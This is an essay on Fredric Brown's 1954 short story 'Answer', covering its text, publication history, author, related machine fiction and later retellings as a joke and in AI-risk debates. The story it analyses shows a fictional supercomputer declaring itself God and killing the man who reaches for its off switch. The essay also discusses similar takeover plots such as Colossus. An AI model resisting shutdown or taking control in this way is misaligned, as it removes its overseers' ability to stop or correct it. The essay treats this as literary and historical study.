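# Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954): the computer that declares itself God

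## The story, its author and its first publication

"Answer" is a 252-word science-fiction story by the American writer Fredric Brown (1906–1972). E. P. Dutton of New York published it in September 1954 in *Angels and Spaceships*, a collection of Brown's short fiction. In the story, people join every computer in the inhabited universe into one machine and ask it whether there is a God. The machine replies that now there is, and lightning strikes down the man who tries to switch it off. Anthologists have reprinted the story ever since. The same plot also circulates as an anonymous joke, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used both the story and the joke.

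That last group of writers uses three terms that Brown does not. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. An off switch is any means by which people can stop a running machine. The control problem is the question of how people could keep a superintelligence acting as they want. Brown writes of a "supercalculator", a switch, and a man who jumps for the switch too late.

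### The plot and the wording

Brown's *Answer*, as reprinted in the Baen anthology *The World Turned Upside Down* (2005), opens at a ceremony. Dwar Ev solders the last connection of a vast circuit with gold while a dozen television cameras send pictures of him across the universe by "sub-ether", a fictional broadcasting medium. He then moves to a switch that will link the "monster computing machines" of ninety-six billion planets into one "cybernetics machine" with the knowledge of every galaxy. (Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was a new and fashionable word in 1954.) A second man, Dwar Reyn, speaks briefly to an audience of trillions, pauses, and gives the order. Dwar Ev throws the switch. Power hums, and lights flash and settle along a panel miles long.

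Dwar Ev offers his colleague Dwar Reyn the honour of the first question. Dwar Reyn says he will ask one that no single machine has been able to answer, turns to face the new machine, and asks, "Is there a God?" The voice replies at once, "without the clicking of a single relay", "Yes, now there is a God." Relays were the electromechanical switches that clattered inside early computers. Dwar Ev, suddenly afraid, leaps for the switch. A bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut, welding its contacts together so that the current keeps flowing and the machine stays on.

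People who retell the story often make the machine smaller. The *Fredric Brown* page on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, has all the computers "in the world" linked together, and other versions stop at one galaxy. Brown's machine links the computers of "all the populated planets in the universe". Retellers also tend to give the reply as "There is now", which is the wording of the joke. Brown puts "now" second, straight after "Yes", which makes the reply sound slightly calmer than when the word comes at the end.

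Copies of Brown's *Answer* differ slightly. The one on John Spence's website has the sub-ether carrying pictures "throughout" the universe, where the Baen printing has "through". The one on the website of Calum Chace, a writer on AI, omits an "a" before "single relay" and adds a "the" elsewhere. All three have the same six-word reply and are 252 words long, excluding the title and counting hyphenated words as one. That is shorter than the 300 to 500 words that the novelist David Drake, in his preface to the Baen printing, gives for stories of this kind.

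### How the vignette works

Drake calls the form a vignette, meaning a complete story of one to three pages, usually built around its last lines. He calls Brown its master and says his own attempts to duplicate "Answer" all failed.

Most of the story is preparation. Dwar Reyn asks the question only after 198 of its 252 words, and nearly all of those words are about size and ceremony. One 49-word sentence, almost a fifth of the story, describes what the switch will do and uses "all" six times. The numbers are there to suggest vastness, though an audience of "trillions" spread over ninety-six billion planets could mean only a few dozen people on each. But someone reading at normal speed notices only that this is the biggest possible machine and that everyone is watching.

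Brown leaves a great deal out of this one-page story. Nobody says what the machine is for beyond combining knowledge, and its first use is to answer a question that Dwar Reyn has the honour of asking in front of cameras. Nobody mentions a safeguard, a test or a plan for failure, and the only way to stop the machine is the switch that started it. The machine gives no motive for what it does to Dwar Ev, and Brown doesn't explain how a calculator can command lightning. It isn't clear whether "Dwar" is a title or a family name. Dwar Reyn drops out of the story after asking his question. Brown writes that the bolt "struck him down", leaving the reader to infer that Dwar Ev dies. A ten-page story would need to fill these gaps, but this one is so short that hardly anyone notices them on a first reading. Because Brown left them open, later readers have been able to fill them in very different ways.

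The reply is an ordinary punchline. Dwar Reyn has asked about a fact that was presumably settled long before anyone built a computer, but the machine treats it as a question about the present and offers itself as the answer. The word "now" has occurred only once before, when Dwar Reyn gave the order to throw the switch, so the same word is used to start the machine and to announce the god. If Brown had ended the story there, at word 221, it would have been a joke in which nobody died, and the reader could have taken the reply as a boast or a malfunction.

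Brown continues for thirty-one words after the computer declares itself God. The fear on Dwar Ev's face shows the reader how to take the declaration. Brown then returns to the switch, which he introduced in the second paragraph and which the reader has known only as the means of turning the machine on. "He leaped to grab the switch" raises the hope that it might also turn the machine off. In the final sentence, lightning strikes Dwar Ev down and fuses the switch shut, so the story ends with the switch rather than the man. The lightning also supports the computer's claim, since gods traditionally throw lightning from a clear sky.

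Brown often wrote vignettes like this one. *Brown, Fredric*, in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, lists thirty-eight among the forty-seven pieces in his 1961 collection *Nightmares and Geezenstacks* and describes their "sudden joke climaxes whose ironies are often cruel". "Answer" fits that description closely, except that its cruelty comes just after the joke.

### The publication record

"Answer" seems to have first appeared in Brown's collection *Angels and Spaceships*, not in a magazine. Telltale Books' entry on the story gives the collection, dated September 1954, as its first publication. The copyright page of *The Best of Fredric Brown* (1976), edited by Robert Bloch, also credits "Answer" to the 1954 collection, though it credits most of the other stories to magazines. That page isn't wholly reliable, since another of the book's stories, "Jaycee", could not be found in the magazine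 credited there, according to the Locus Index to Science Fiction.

The Dutton hardcover cost $2.75. "Answer" first appeared in paperback in 1956, when Bantam reissued the collection as *Star Shine* for 25 cents. Victor Gollancz published a British hardcover under the original title.

Author Wars' *Answer*, an online bibliography, lists several dozen later printings. The English crime novelist Edmund Crispin included the story in *Best SF Three* in 1958 and *The Stars and Under* in 1968, and Brian Aldiss put it in *Space Opera* in 1974. It also appeared in *From These Ashes*, the 2001 collection of Brown's complete short science fiction, and in Penguin's *A Science Fiction Omnibus* in 2007. The Science Fiction Awards Database lists it in two Baen anthologies, the second being *If This Goes Wrong...*. The story was also reprinted in *The Monster Book of Monsters*.

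"Answer" was also reprinted in anthologies about computers. An early one was Damon Knight's *The Metal Smile* (1968), whose cover copy is reproduced in Schlock Value's blog post *Answer*. The copy opens with a version of the warning printed on punched cards, not to fold, bend or mutilate, dates "our cybernetic society" from it, and suggests that thinking machines may prove better at surviving than their makers. *Computers, Computers, Computers: In Fiction and in Verse* came out in 1977. Others were *Inside Information: Computers in Fiction*, from the textbook publisher Addison-Wesley; the 627-page *Machines That Think*; and two books from children's publishers, *Those Amazing Electronic Thinking Machines!* and the 48-page *Thinking Machines*. Many people, some of them at school, must therefore have first read "Answer" as a story about computers rather than as a story by Fredric Brown.

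A Dutch translation appeared in 1957 and an Italian one in 1961, and by 1990 the story existed in at least ten languages. Most of the titles mean "answer". A 1984 German version is instead called *Du sollst dir kein Bild machen*, the opening of the commandment against graven images, which suggests from the start that the machine's builders are guilty of idolatry.

### Fredric Brown

The fullest recent account of Brown's life is Curtis Evans's CrimeReads article *Fredric Brown: Chronicler of Con Artists, Clowns, and Capitalist Excess* (December 2024). Brown grew up in Cincinnati, and both his parents had died by the time he turned twenty. He worked as a stenographer and an insurance agent, and in the 1930s as a proofreader for the *Milwaukee Journal* and for various pulps, the cheap fiction magazines of the period. He later told a newspaper that what he proofread gave him "professional nausea",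 and he decided he could do better. Between 1940 and 1945 he published more than 120 stories in the pulps, most of them crime fiction. His first science-fiction story, "Not Yet the End", appeared in the magazine *Captain Future* in 1941.

Brown's first novel, *The Fabulous Clipjoint* (1947), is a murder story set in Chicago. According to its Publishers Weekly review, it won the Mystery Writers of America's 1948 Edgar award for best first novel. Evans counts twenty-one more crime novels, five science-fiction novels and one mainstream novel after it. He thinks the success of the first book encouraged Brown to give up editing work and write full-time. Bloch instead recalls that Brown left the newspaper for an editing job in New York. Brown had understood over the telephone that the job paid $7,500 a year, but learned when he arrived that it paid $75 a week.

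Bloch, who met Brown in Milwaukee in the early 1940s, describes a small, soft-spoken man, a grammatical purist and compulsive punster who worked out plots on long bus rides because the monotony helped. Those habits suit a writer of one-page stories. Bloch is less reliable on dates. He seems to place Brown's discovery of the "short-short" in the years of the men's magazines, after the mainstream novel of 1958, but "Answer" and the other very short pieces in *Angels and Spaceships* show that Brown was writing them by 1954.

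Brown published nothing after 1965 and died in Tucson, Arizona, in 1972. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *First Fandom Hall of Fame Award* lists him among the 2026 entrants. He received the posthumous award, which First Fandom, an organisation named for the earliest generation of science-fiction fans, created in 1994 for people who did not get the recognition they deserved while alive. As far as Bloch knew, Brown never went to a science-fiction convention.

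### Brown on God, and on "Answer"

Brown was an atheist, and he explained why in "It's Only Everything", an essay in the April 1965 issue of the magazine *Goliard*, which Evans summarises at length. A young Jehovah's Witness had called on Brown, who was hung over and in pyjamas. Brown listened to him and thought about the missionary he might have become. He writes that his father was an atheist and his mother a mild agnostic, but that they sent him to a Presbyterian Sunday school so that he could judge religion for himself. When he was fourteen, he learned that his mother was dying of cancer. He prayed for a miracle and promised God that he would become a missionary in return. After she died, he concluded that Christianity, apart from some of its ethics, was "a mess of crap", and he says he was relieved to admit it.

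Evans checked the story against the records and found that parts of it were wrong. Brown's mother died in December 1923, when he was seventeen; it was his grandmother who died in 1920. Both parents came from devout Presbyterian families, so the church was not a casual choice. Evans can't say whether Brown misremembered, wanted a more touching age, or was embarrassed at having wept at seventeen. In 1956 Brown had told the Tucson Press Club, perhaps as a joke, that he had never written a true word in his life. The errors cast little doubt on his atheism, but they make the essay better evidence of what he believed in 1965 than of how he came to believe it.

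It is hard to say how far any of this bears on "Answer", because no comment from Brown on what he meant by the story has turned up. The "now" in the machine's line "now there is a God" is consistent with his belief that there was no God. But the essay came more than ten years after the story, and Evans, who relates several of the crime novels to Brown's life, never mentions "Answer". Bloch talked over plots with Brown for years and chose "Answer" for his selection, but in his introduction he singles out other work and reports no remark by Brown about this story.

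## Brown's other machine stories and the godlike computers of his time

Brown had been writing about strange machines for twelve years when he published "Answer", and the first ones came from the print shop. Most newspapers then set their type on a Linotype machine. An operator pressed keys to drop brass moulds of the letters into a row, and the machine cast the row in hot metal as one solid line. In *Four Fredric Brown SF Stories from 1942 and '43*, the blogger mporcius (2020) cites the writer Barry Malzberg as saying that Brown had worked as a Linotype operator. Two of Brown's stories depend on the machine, and one of them is the closest thing he wrote to a first attempt at "Answer".

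### The Linotype that believed what it set

"Etaoin Shrdlu" (February 1942) takes its title from the nonsense a Linotype operator produces by running a finger down the first two rows of keys. In the story, a stranger rents the Linotype of George Ronson, who edits a small country newspaper, to set a secret formula. The formula gives "pseudolife" to inanimate objects, and the stranger's people use it on their robots. He later writes to warn Ronson that the formula may have affected the machine, but Ronson thinks he is a crank and throws the letter away.

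The trouble builds over several weeks. At first the Linotype follows the copy on its clipboard, spelling mistakes included, no matter which keys the operator presses. Then it speeds up from six lines a minute to a hundred and starts making type metal out of waste paper and earth. Ronson takes in work from New York publishers at a profit of fifty dollars an hour and works twenty hours a day because he can't bear to lose the money. The narrator, a retired Linotype operator named Walter, tells him more than once to smash the machine. When Ronson finally tries, it squirts hot metal at his hand. He cuts the power both inside and outside the building, but the machine generates its own.

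What the machine wants depends on what it has just read. After a book on socialism and labour relations it issues a manifesto and goes on a forty-hour week. After some romance magazines it demands a second Linotype within twenty-four hours. By then it can roll across the floor, and Ronson is working for it, afraid of what it might do if he refused.

Walter finds a way to stop the machine, which believes everything people feed it and has no other ideas. He collects a dozen books on Buddhism and feeds them in page by page from morning until ten at night, when the Linotype slows down and stops, convinced that all effort is futile. The two men take it apart and bury it in the yard, in the hole left by the earth it had eaten.

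The off switch also fails in "Answer", but Dwar Ev has much less time to act than Ronson, who gets weeks of warning and spends most of them getting rich. Dwar Ev is frightened and leaps for the switch at once, and is still too late. Walter's cure wouldn't have helped him either. It worked because the Linotype was ignorant and somebody could choose its next book, whereas the supercalculator starts out with all the knowledge of all the galaxies and so presumably already knows about Buddhism.

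"Etaoin Shrdlu" (1942) belongs, according to mporcius, to a familiar class of older science fiction in which the hero wins through superior knowledge or quick thinking. Such a story needs room for several attempts to fail before one succeeds. "Answer" (1954) is a vignette and lacks that room, which is partly why its characters run out of time. The contrast between the two stories is therefore not enough to conclude that Brown had grown more afraid of machines.

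### Machines under orders

The second Linotype story, "The Angelic Angleworm" (1943), has no dangerous machine. mporcius, who found it long and boring, recounts the full plot. Charlie Wills is digging for fishing worms when one grows wings and a halo and flies away. More impossible things happen to him, each exactly fifty-one hours and ten minutes after the last. He feels hate for a man whipping a horse, and wakes up in hospital with severe sunburn, though it had been raining. A duck appears in a museum case of Chinese coins. In despair, he tries to swallow lye and finds a Romanian coin in his mouth.

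The events are misprints. A Linotype in Heaven sets the type of Charlie's life, and it has a fault with the letter "e". The angleworm became an "angelworm", "hate" became "heat", a Chinese tael became a teal, and lye became a ley. Once Charlie understands this, he travels to a town called Haveen and steps over the boundary just as the next misprint is due. The misprint puts him in Heaven, where he complains and God's head compositor corrects the errors. The machine has no will of its own and belongs to God. Brown was an atheist, but he was willing to include a God when a plot required one.

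Mekky, in the novel *What Mad Universe*, is a loyal thinking machine. The hero, Keith Winton, edits science-fiction magazines until a failed moon rocket throws him into another universe, where Earth is at war with Arcturus. In the version that Startling Stories printed in 1948, a year before the book, Mekky is a "mechanical brain" in a floating sphere. It speaks inside people's heads and carries messages for "my master Dopelle", the hero of the war. Mekky tells Winton in private that the war is near a crisis, which the newspapers don't report. It could evidently do a good deal of harm, but it helps Winton get out of that universe. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains that the novel's joke is to make the stock conventions of pulp science fiction real in this other universe. An all-knowing and obedient brain may be one more convention that Brown is teasing.

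Brown's "Honeymoon in Hell" (1950) features a government-owned computer. The story takes place in 1962, when every baby born on Earth is suddenly a girl. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, November 1950*, a review of the issue that carried the story, American officials are running out of ideas and turn to Junior, the largest cybernetic computer in the country. Junior suggests that the cause may be local to the Earth and that married couples should test this by conceiving a child on the Moon. The government picks a former rocket pilot, marries him by remote ceremony to a Russian one, and sends them separately to a lunar crater called Hell. As in "Answer", people put a question to the computer, but here they also decide what to do with the reply.

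### "The Weapon"

*The Weapon* (Brown, 1951) has no thinking machine, but it gives the most direct warning about technology of any of these stories. Dr James Graham is the key scientist on a project to build "a rather ultimate" weapon. He lives with his fifteen-year-old son Harry, who has the mind of a small child. A stranger called Niemand, German for "nobody", comes to the door and asks whether humanity is ready for such a weapon. Graham, who has heard all the arguments, replies that he is only a scientist and that the weapon is a by-product of advancing science. Niemand politely gives up and asks for a drink. While Graham is in the kitchen, Niemand gives Harry a revolver as a present. Graham finds the boy holding it after Niemand has left, takes it away with shaking hands, and thinks that "only a madman would give a loaded revolver to an idiot."

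Graham is guilty by his own standard, since he is about to give the whole species something far worse than a revolver. The weapon has no will of its own, so the danger lies wholly in who holds it. Graham gets the revolver back in time, but the story ends before he decides anything about his work. The story is an argument by analogy, with the usual weakness that the comparison may not hold. Humanity might be more like an adult than like Harry, and Niemand offers no evidence that it isn't.

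Brown's opinion wasn't fixed, either. Author Wars' *The Weapon* lists the story in *Astounding Science Fiction* for April 1951. The same magazine had run his "Letter to a Phoenix" in August 1949. Its narrator, who has lived through 180,000 years of atomic wars, reports that other intelligent races climb steadily to their limit and then die out, and that only humanity is immortal, because it keeps blowing itself up and starting again. The ultimate weapon therefore saves the human race in the earlier story.

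### Whether the stories add up to a view

These stories don't show a consistent view of machines. One machine enslaves its owner, another has a sticking letter, and Mekky and Junior do as people ask. In the six years before "Answer" appeared in 1954, Brown published two stories in which powerful artificial brains did not turn on their makers, which counts against reading "Answer" as his belief that a sufficiently powerful computer would. The simpler explanation is that he chose whichever machine gave him the ending he wanted.

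Brown's opinion of people is more consistent. Ronson knows that something is wrong and carries on for the money. Graham won't think about how his work will be used. The builders in "Answer" arrange for television cameras and gold solder but apparently make no other preparations. The crime writer Bill Pronzini, quoted in CrimeReads, describes Brown's outlook as "The joke is on us" and adds that the joke often turns nasty. That description fits the machine stories better than any theory of computers does. But the pattern comes from a few stories out of a very large output, and "The Angelic Angleworm", where heaven's equipment is at fault, doesn't fit it.

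### Campbell, Clarke and Jones

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* describes the artificial brains of the early pulps as prone to go mad and attack their creators, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926) and Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930). John W. Campbell, who edited *Unknown*, the magazine that published both of Brown's Linotype stories, had helped to give readers a kinder sort. In his story "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, a benevolent machine intelligence has provided for people so generously that they are in danger of stagnating, so it says goodbye and leaves. Campbell's machine has something like the power of Brown's, and people have no more say over it, but they want it to stay.

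Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), published a year before "Answer", also involves a computer and God. Tibetan monks hire a computer to print every possible name of God. They believe that God made human beings to compile this list, and that the world will have served its purpose once the list is complete. The job would take fifteen thousand years by hand, but the machine does it in about a hundred days. The two Western engineers who run it think the monks are deluded, and they slip away before the end to avoid an unpleasant scene. Then they look up and see the stars going out. Clarke's computer is a mindless printer serving a God who already exists, whereas in "Answer" people create God by building the computer.

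D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) explains much of what Brown left out about how a computer could take control. The American government hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer and seals it off so thoroughly that no enemy can tamper with it, which means that its makers can't either. Colossus finds its Soviet counterpart, joins forces with it, and fires missiles when people disobey. It therefore lacks an off switch for a sensible military reason, and it threatens people with warheads, whereas Brown's computer uses lightning from a clear sky. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the novel under computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up", separately from "Answer", which it lists among stories of computers that become literally godlike. The two groups are hard to separate, because Brown's machine says it is God and commands lightning, and a reader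 could call that a delusion with power behind it too.

### Asimov's "The Last Question"

Readers most often compare "Answer" with Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", which *Science Fiction Quarterly* published in November 1956, two years after Brown's story. It begins in 2061, when a giant computer called Multivac has just given humanity full use of the Sun's energy. Two of its attendants, slightly drunk, make a five-dollar bet and argue about whether the energy will last for ever. It won't, because of entropy, the tendency of usable energy to run down until nothing more can happen. They ask Multivac whether entropy can be reversed, and it replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer.

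Asimov then repeats the scene over a vast span of time, and at each stage somebody asks the question again and gets the same reply. People spread through the galaxy and beyond, give up their bodies, and finally merge into a single mind. The computer's successors grow too, until the last of them exists outside ordinary space. After the stars have died and the final human mind has merged with the machine, it keeps working on the one question it has never answered and finds out how to reverse entropy. Nobody is left to tell, so it answers by demonstration. It says "Let there be light", and there is light.

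The plots of "Answer" and "The Last Question" look alike in outline. In both, people ask the greatest of all computers a question that no earlier one could answer, and the computer turns out to be God. The publisher Jim Baen, in his afterword to Brown's story in *The World Turned Upside Down*, recalls that he read "Answer" some years after "The Last Question" and at first thought, "It's the same story!" He then decided that it was nothing like the same story and "just happened to have the same plot". He says the experience made him worry less about originality and more about how well a writer told a story, and that he built three lines of science fiction on that principle.

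Baen is right about the stories, but he concedes too much on the plot. Asimov's characters need help when they ask whether they and everything else must die, while Dwar Reyn's question is ceremonial. Asimov's machine admits for trillions of years that it doesn't know, and acts only when it does. Brown's replies before a relay can click, so nobody can tell whether it has worked anything out. Asimov's machine also never calls itself God, leaving the reader to infer this from the words of Genesis, whereas Brown's declares itself God to an audience of trillions.

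The stories differ most in their endings, with the creation of the world in Asimov's and a thunderbolt in Brown's. By then Asimov's machine has absorbed everyone, willingly as far as he tells us, so there is no one for it to rule or kill and no one who would want to switch it off. Brown's has been running for perhaps a minute and has already met opposition. Asimov could write the gentler version partly because he believed in it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that he had consistently favoured the idea of a society run by machines since "The Evitable Conflict" in 1950. He could have read Brown's story, which appeared two years before his own, though Baen doesn't suggest that he did.

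### What was new in "Answer"

Machines treated as gods and computers linked together both appeared in fiction before Brown's "Answer". In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate cells while a worldwide Machine feeds them and carries their conversations, and they come to pray to it and to its instruction manual. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) has household computers linked in something like the internet. By 1954, hostile artificial brains had been appearing in fiction for nearly thirty years, and Clarke had already written a story involving a computer and God.

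Brown seems to have invented the exchange in which someone asks a computer whether God exists and it replies that it has just become God. Forster's worshippers make their Machine divine, but it doesn't claim divinity itself. Brown's machine does so on its first use, in answer to a sincere question, and immediately enforces the claim. Frank Herbert's 1966 novel *Destination: Void* ends with a ship's computer demanding worship, but it came twelve years after "Answer".

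The computer in "Answer" is the earliest literally godlike one that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names. The entry gives examples and doesn't try to establish which came first, and the pulps printed thousands of stories that hardly anyone has reread, so an earlier case may turn up. Even if Brown's story was the first in print, the joke could have circulated for years before anyone wrote it down.

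## From printed story to anonymous joke to example in AI debates

By 1968 Arthur C. Clarke was already complaining that people quoted "Answer" without crediting Brown. Near the end of *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), an essay on artificial intelligence, he called it the most famous short science-fiction story of the age and expected his readers to have guessed which story he meant. He thought it "high time" that Brown got some credit from "the journalists who endlessly rediscover and quote him".

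Clarke got the story wrong, however. In his version, the supercomputer replies, in a voice of thunder, "Now there is," only after making sure that people no longer control its power supply. Brown's machine replies at once and deals with the switch afterwards, when a man jumps for it. Clarke also wrote that the story was almost twenty years old, which would date it to around 1949, five years before the first known printing. He was probably working from memory. Clarke admired Brown and wanted him to have the credit but still muddled the events, the wording and the date, so it isn't surprising that other people retold the story without Brown's name.

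### The joke and its tellers

The novelist Michael Kurland told the story as a joke in 1984, in *The computer in science fiction*, an essay for the computer anthology *Digital Deli*. In his version, a group of "computer geniuses" build the world's most powerful thinking machine, give it software that lets it learn, and feed it everything humanity knows, including the religious and the occult. At the unveiling, their leader asks whether there is a god, and the computer replies, "There is now." This version has no switch or lightning, and nobody is afraid. Kurland adds that the same idea takes up to two hours as a film and a whole book as a novel.

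In the mid-1980s the joke was also told as an anecdote about President Eisenhower. *The Power of Myth* (1988) records a conversation between Joseph Campbell, a scholar of mythology, and the journalist Bill Moyers. WIST, an online collection of quotations, dates their interviews to 1985–86. Campbell says that his new computer reminds him of an Old Testament god, "with a lot of rules and no mercy". Moyers starts to mention a "fetching story" about Eisenhower and the first computers, and Campbell finishes it. Eisenhower goes into a room full of computers and asks whether there is a God. Lights flash, wheels turn, and after a while a voice says, "Now there is." Both men evidently knew the story well, but neither mentions Brown. Neither seems worried by it, since Campbell goes on to describe the inside of his computer as a "hierarchy of angels". The event can't have happened as he tells it, because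 no computer of the 1950s could answer a spoken question about God.

Preachers also used the joke. Bible Study Tools' *Search For God* (2007) reprints a version from the May/June 1990 issue of *Sermons Illustrated*, in which "Warren Buffet at M.I.T." asks a computer that knows everything whether there is a God. The computer whirls and buzzes, then replies, "There is Now!" The item doesn't state a moral, so preachers could add their own.

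Ten years later Alwyn Scott, reviewing a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, remembered it as a "widely circulated joke" from the days of the first computers. In Scott's version, the engineers wait through several tense minutes of clicking and flashing before a card pops out with the words "There is now." The website zuihitsu.org reproduces the passage under the title *Inventing Gods*.

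In a version from the early years of the web, the computer keeps complaining that it lacks processing power, so its builders add every PC on the internet and then every chip in the world's appliances, cars and digital watches. The teller had independently restored something like Brown's idea of joining all the machines together.

*UNIVAC's birthday* (2025), a blog post, attaches the "old joke" to UNIVAC, the first American commercial computer. The machine hums for several minutes and produces a card that reads "THERE IS NOW." The post explains that the real UNIVAC read magnetic tape and needed a special converter for punched cards, so the card in the joke probably didn't come from a description of that machine. It also mentions that CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the 1952 presidential election, and that the computer correctly predicted Eisenhower's win. That broadcast may be how Eisenhower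 got into the joke.

Stephen Hawking's version, in Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview* (June 2014), probably reached the largest audience. He kept the lightning but named no author.

| Year | Teller | Machine | Reply | Lightning | Brown named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Brown | All the computers of the inhabited universe | "Yes, now there is a God." | Yes | Author |
| 1968 | Clarke, in Playboy | A supercomputer | "Now there is." | No | Yes |
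| 1984 | Kurland | The world's most powerful thinking machine | "There is now." | No | Yes, after the joke |
| 1988 | Campbell and Moyers | A room full of computers | "Now there is." | No | No |
| 1990 | *Sermons Illustrated*, in Bible Study Tools | "The ultimate computer" at MIT | "There is Now!" | No | No |
| 2000 | Scott, in *Inventing Gods* | The most powerful computer yet conceived | "There is now." | No | No |
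| 2014 | Hawking, on Last Week Tonight | "An intelligent computer" | "There is now." | Yes | No |
| 2025 | *UNIVAC's birthday* | UNIVAC | "THERE IS NOW." | No | No |

Most of the changes suit a story that people tell aloud. The reply gets shorter and usually ends on "now". Tellers also make the audience wait for it. Brown's machine answers "without the clicking of a single relay", while Scott's machine clicks and clacks for minutes. On the page, the instant reply shows the machine's power, but a person telling a joke needs a pause before the punchline. The teller also needs to stop once people laugh, which is enough to explain why the lightning disappears.

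*Divine in(ter)vention*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, offers a similar explanation for Brown's missing name. It suggests that his story was so short that people could tell it as a joke, and that it then blended in with other jokes about computers. In one of those, a Pentagon computer is asked in 1967 when America will win the Vietnam War, and it answers 1965. The explanation is plausible, but the post also claims that nobody had been able to identify the story before the blogger's "recent research", although Clarke had identified it in 1968 and Kurland in 1984.

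According to the same post, a scene in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* is "unquestionably a parody" of "Answer". In the book, a giant computer called Deep Thought spends millions of years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and arrives at 42. Before it starts, two philosophers burst in to defend their jobs. One asks what use there is in sitting up half the night arguing about God if the machine will give out his phone number in the morning. Both stories have a giant computer and a question about God, but Deep Thought doesn't claim to be God, and the joke is about philosophers losing their jobs. The enormous wait for an answer is closer to Asimov's "The Last Question" than to anything in Brown. Brown's influence on the scene is unproved, since the post quotes no statement from Adams that he had "Answer" in mind or had even read it.

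### Whether the joke is older than the story

Scott's recollection is the best evidence that the joke came first. He connects the joke with the years when Sunday newspapers ran excited articles about "giant brains" such as ENIAC, the thirty-ton American computer of the mid-1940s. That would leave plenty of time before September 1954 for engineers to tell the joke and for Brown to hear it. But Scott was writing more than forty years later, and his "those days" could easily include the later 1950s. In that case, he and the people he heard it from might have been retelling Brown's story.

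The old-fashioned machines in the joke don't help to date it. The first UNIVAC dates from 1951 and Eisenhower took office in 1953, but someone inventing a period setting in 1980 would have chosen the same names. The same problem came up in July 2002 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. A reviewer had told "an ancient joke from the days of computer punch cards", in which the reply comes out on paper tape. The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick objected in *Yes, now there is a god!* (2002) that this was a famous story by Fredric Brown, not an ancient joke, and that it had appeared in at least seventeen anthologies. He added that the story might well be older than the routine use of punched cards.

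Another subscriber, Chuck Kuecker, pointed out that the United States census had used such cards in 1890. Broderick replied that he meant cards in computers. Kuecker then said that IBM was making programmable machines that used them by the early 1950s, and that he owned a volume of 1951 conference proceedings with pictures of card sorters. So the cards are consistent with a date before or after 1954. Broderick was right that Brown had published the plot and to want him credited. But that doesn't show that the joke came from the story, since a famous story can start out as a joke.

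Kurland writes that a "perverse deus ex machina view of computers" in the fiction of the 1950s "probably first" appeared in "Answer." He doesn't say where the joke came from, though people sometimes take his essay as support for Brown. His claim about the fiction also needs some care, because the same essay describes John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in which people call their Machine by a word meaning God and sacrifice young women to it.

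In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, Marcia Ascher (1962), a mathematician at Ithaca College, surveyed computer fiction for *Computers and Automation*, a trade magazine whose readers were supposedly the people telling the joke. Her account of the themes includes neither the joke nor Brown's story. (It does mention an "Answer", but that one concerns the use of computers to study the mind and seems to be a different story.) The closest match is "The Predicting Machine", in which the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in 2200. The computer answers, "One world under God", and when pressed for the reason explains that humans are extinct. Like Brown's story, it has a solemn question, a pious-sounding reply and bad news for the people who asked. Ascher was writing about published stories and didn't claim to cover them all, so the omission is only weak evidence that the joke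 wasn't yet common.

No printed version from before September 1954 has turned up. An earlier copy in a newspaper's humour column, a company newsletter or a dated letter would show that Brown wasn't the first into print. It would have to contain the exchange itself, since "giant brains" and hard questions were common by then. A copy from the summer of 1954 wouldn't settle who had the idea first, because Brown must have finished the story some time before Dutton printed it. Settling that would take a dated manuscript or a letter in which he said where he got the idea. The failure to find an earlier copy doesn't prove much, because people tell far more jokes than are ever printed.

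On the present evidence, the story probably came before the joke. It is the earliest dated version by fourteen years, and the next, Clarke's, credits Brown. Clarke's version also shows how the story could have turned into the joke, since he knew he was retelling Brown and still shortened the reply to something very like the joke's. It's harder to see why Brown, a careful stylist who relied on punchlines, would have heard "There is now" and replaced it with the slower "Yes, now there is a God," though he may have wanted a calmer line because he had two more paragraphs to go. He may also have picked up an existing joke and added the gold solder and the lightning himself, since The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes many of his shorter works as "vignettes and extended jokes".

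### Uses in debates about AI

Clarke was also one of the first to use the story in a discussion of real machines. His essay in Playboy drew on the mathematician Irving John Good, who had argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and would therefore be the last invention people would need to make. Clarke imagined such machines running the world in the background while a much smaller human population enjoyed itself. He thought they might eventually leave for other stars. The other possibility was the one in Brown's story, which he called "an echo from the future". He suggested that the human role might be "not to worship God—but to create him", after which it would be time to play.

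Clarke's use of the story is oddly cheerful, given that the new god's first act in Brown's version is to strike a man down. Clarke's changes help, because his machine secures its power supply without hurting anyone. He also left out a condition in Good's sentence, which says that the machine will be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

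The AI writer Calum Chace put the story on his website in September 2013, with Brown's name and a link to Brown's books but no comment. The Extropians had discussed who wrote it and when computers began using cards, but they too had not discussed whether anything like it could happen.

Hawking used the story to answer an objection from the comedian John Oliver, who presents Last Week Tonight. Oliver had read out Hawking's warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Hawking said that AI could be a real danger in the not-too-distant future, because it could improve itself and "outsmart us all". Oliver asked why he shouldn't be excited about fighting a robot, and Hawking told him that he would lose. Oliver then asked what a robot could do that he couldn't deal with by unplugging it. Hawking replied with the story of the scientists,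 the intelligent computer and the first question they asked it, ending with a bolt of lightning that struck the plug "so it couldn't be turned off". Oliver called it the most terrifying story he had ever heard, then wondered aloud whether he was talking to Hawking or to Hawking's computer.

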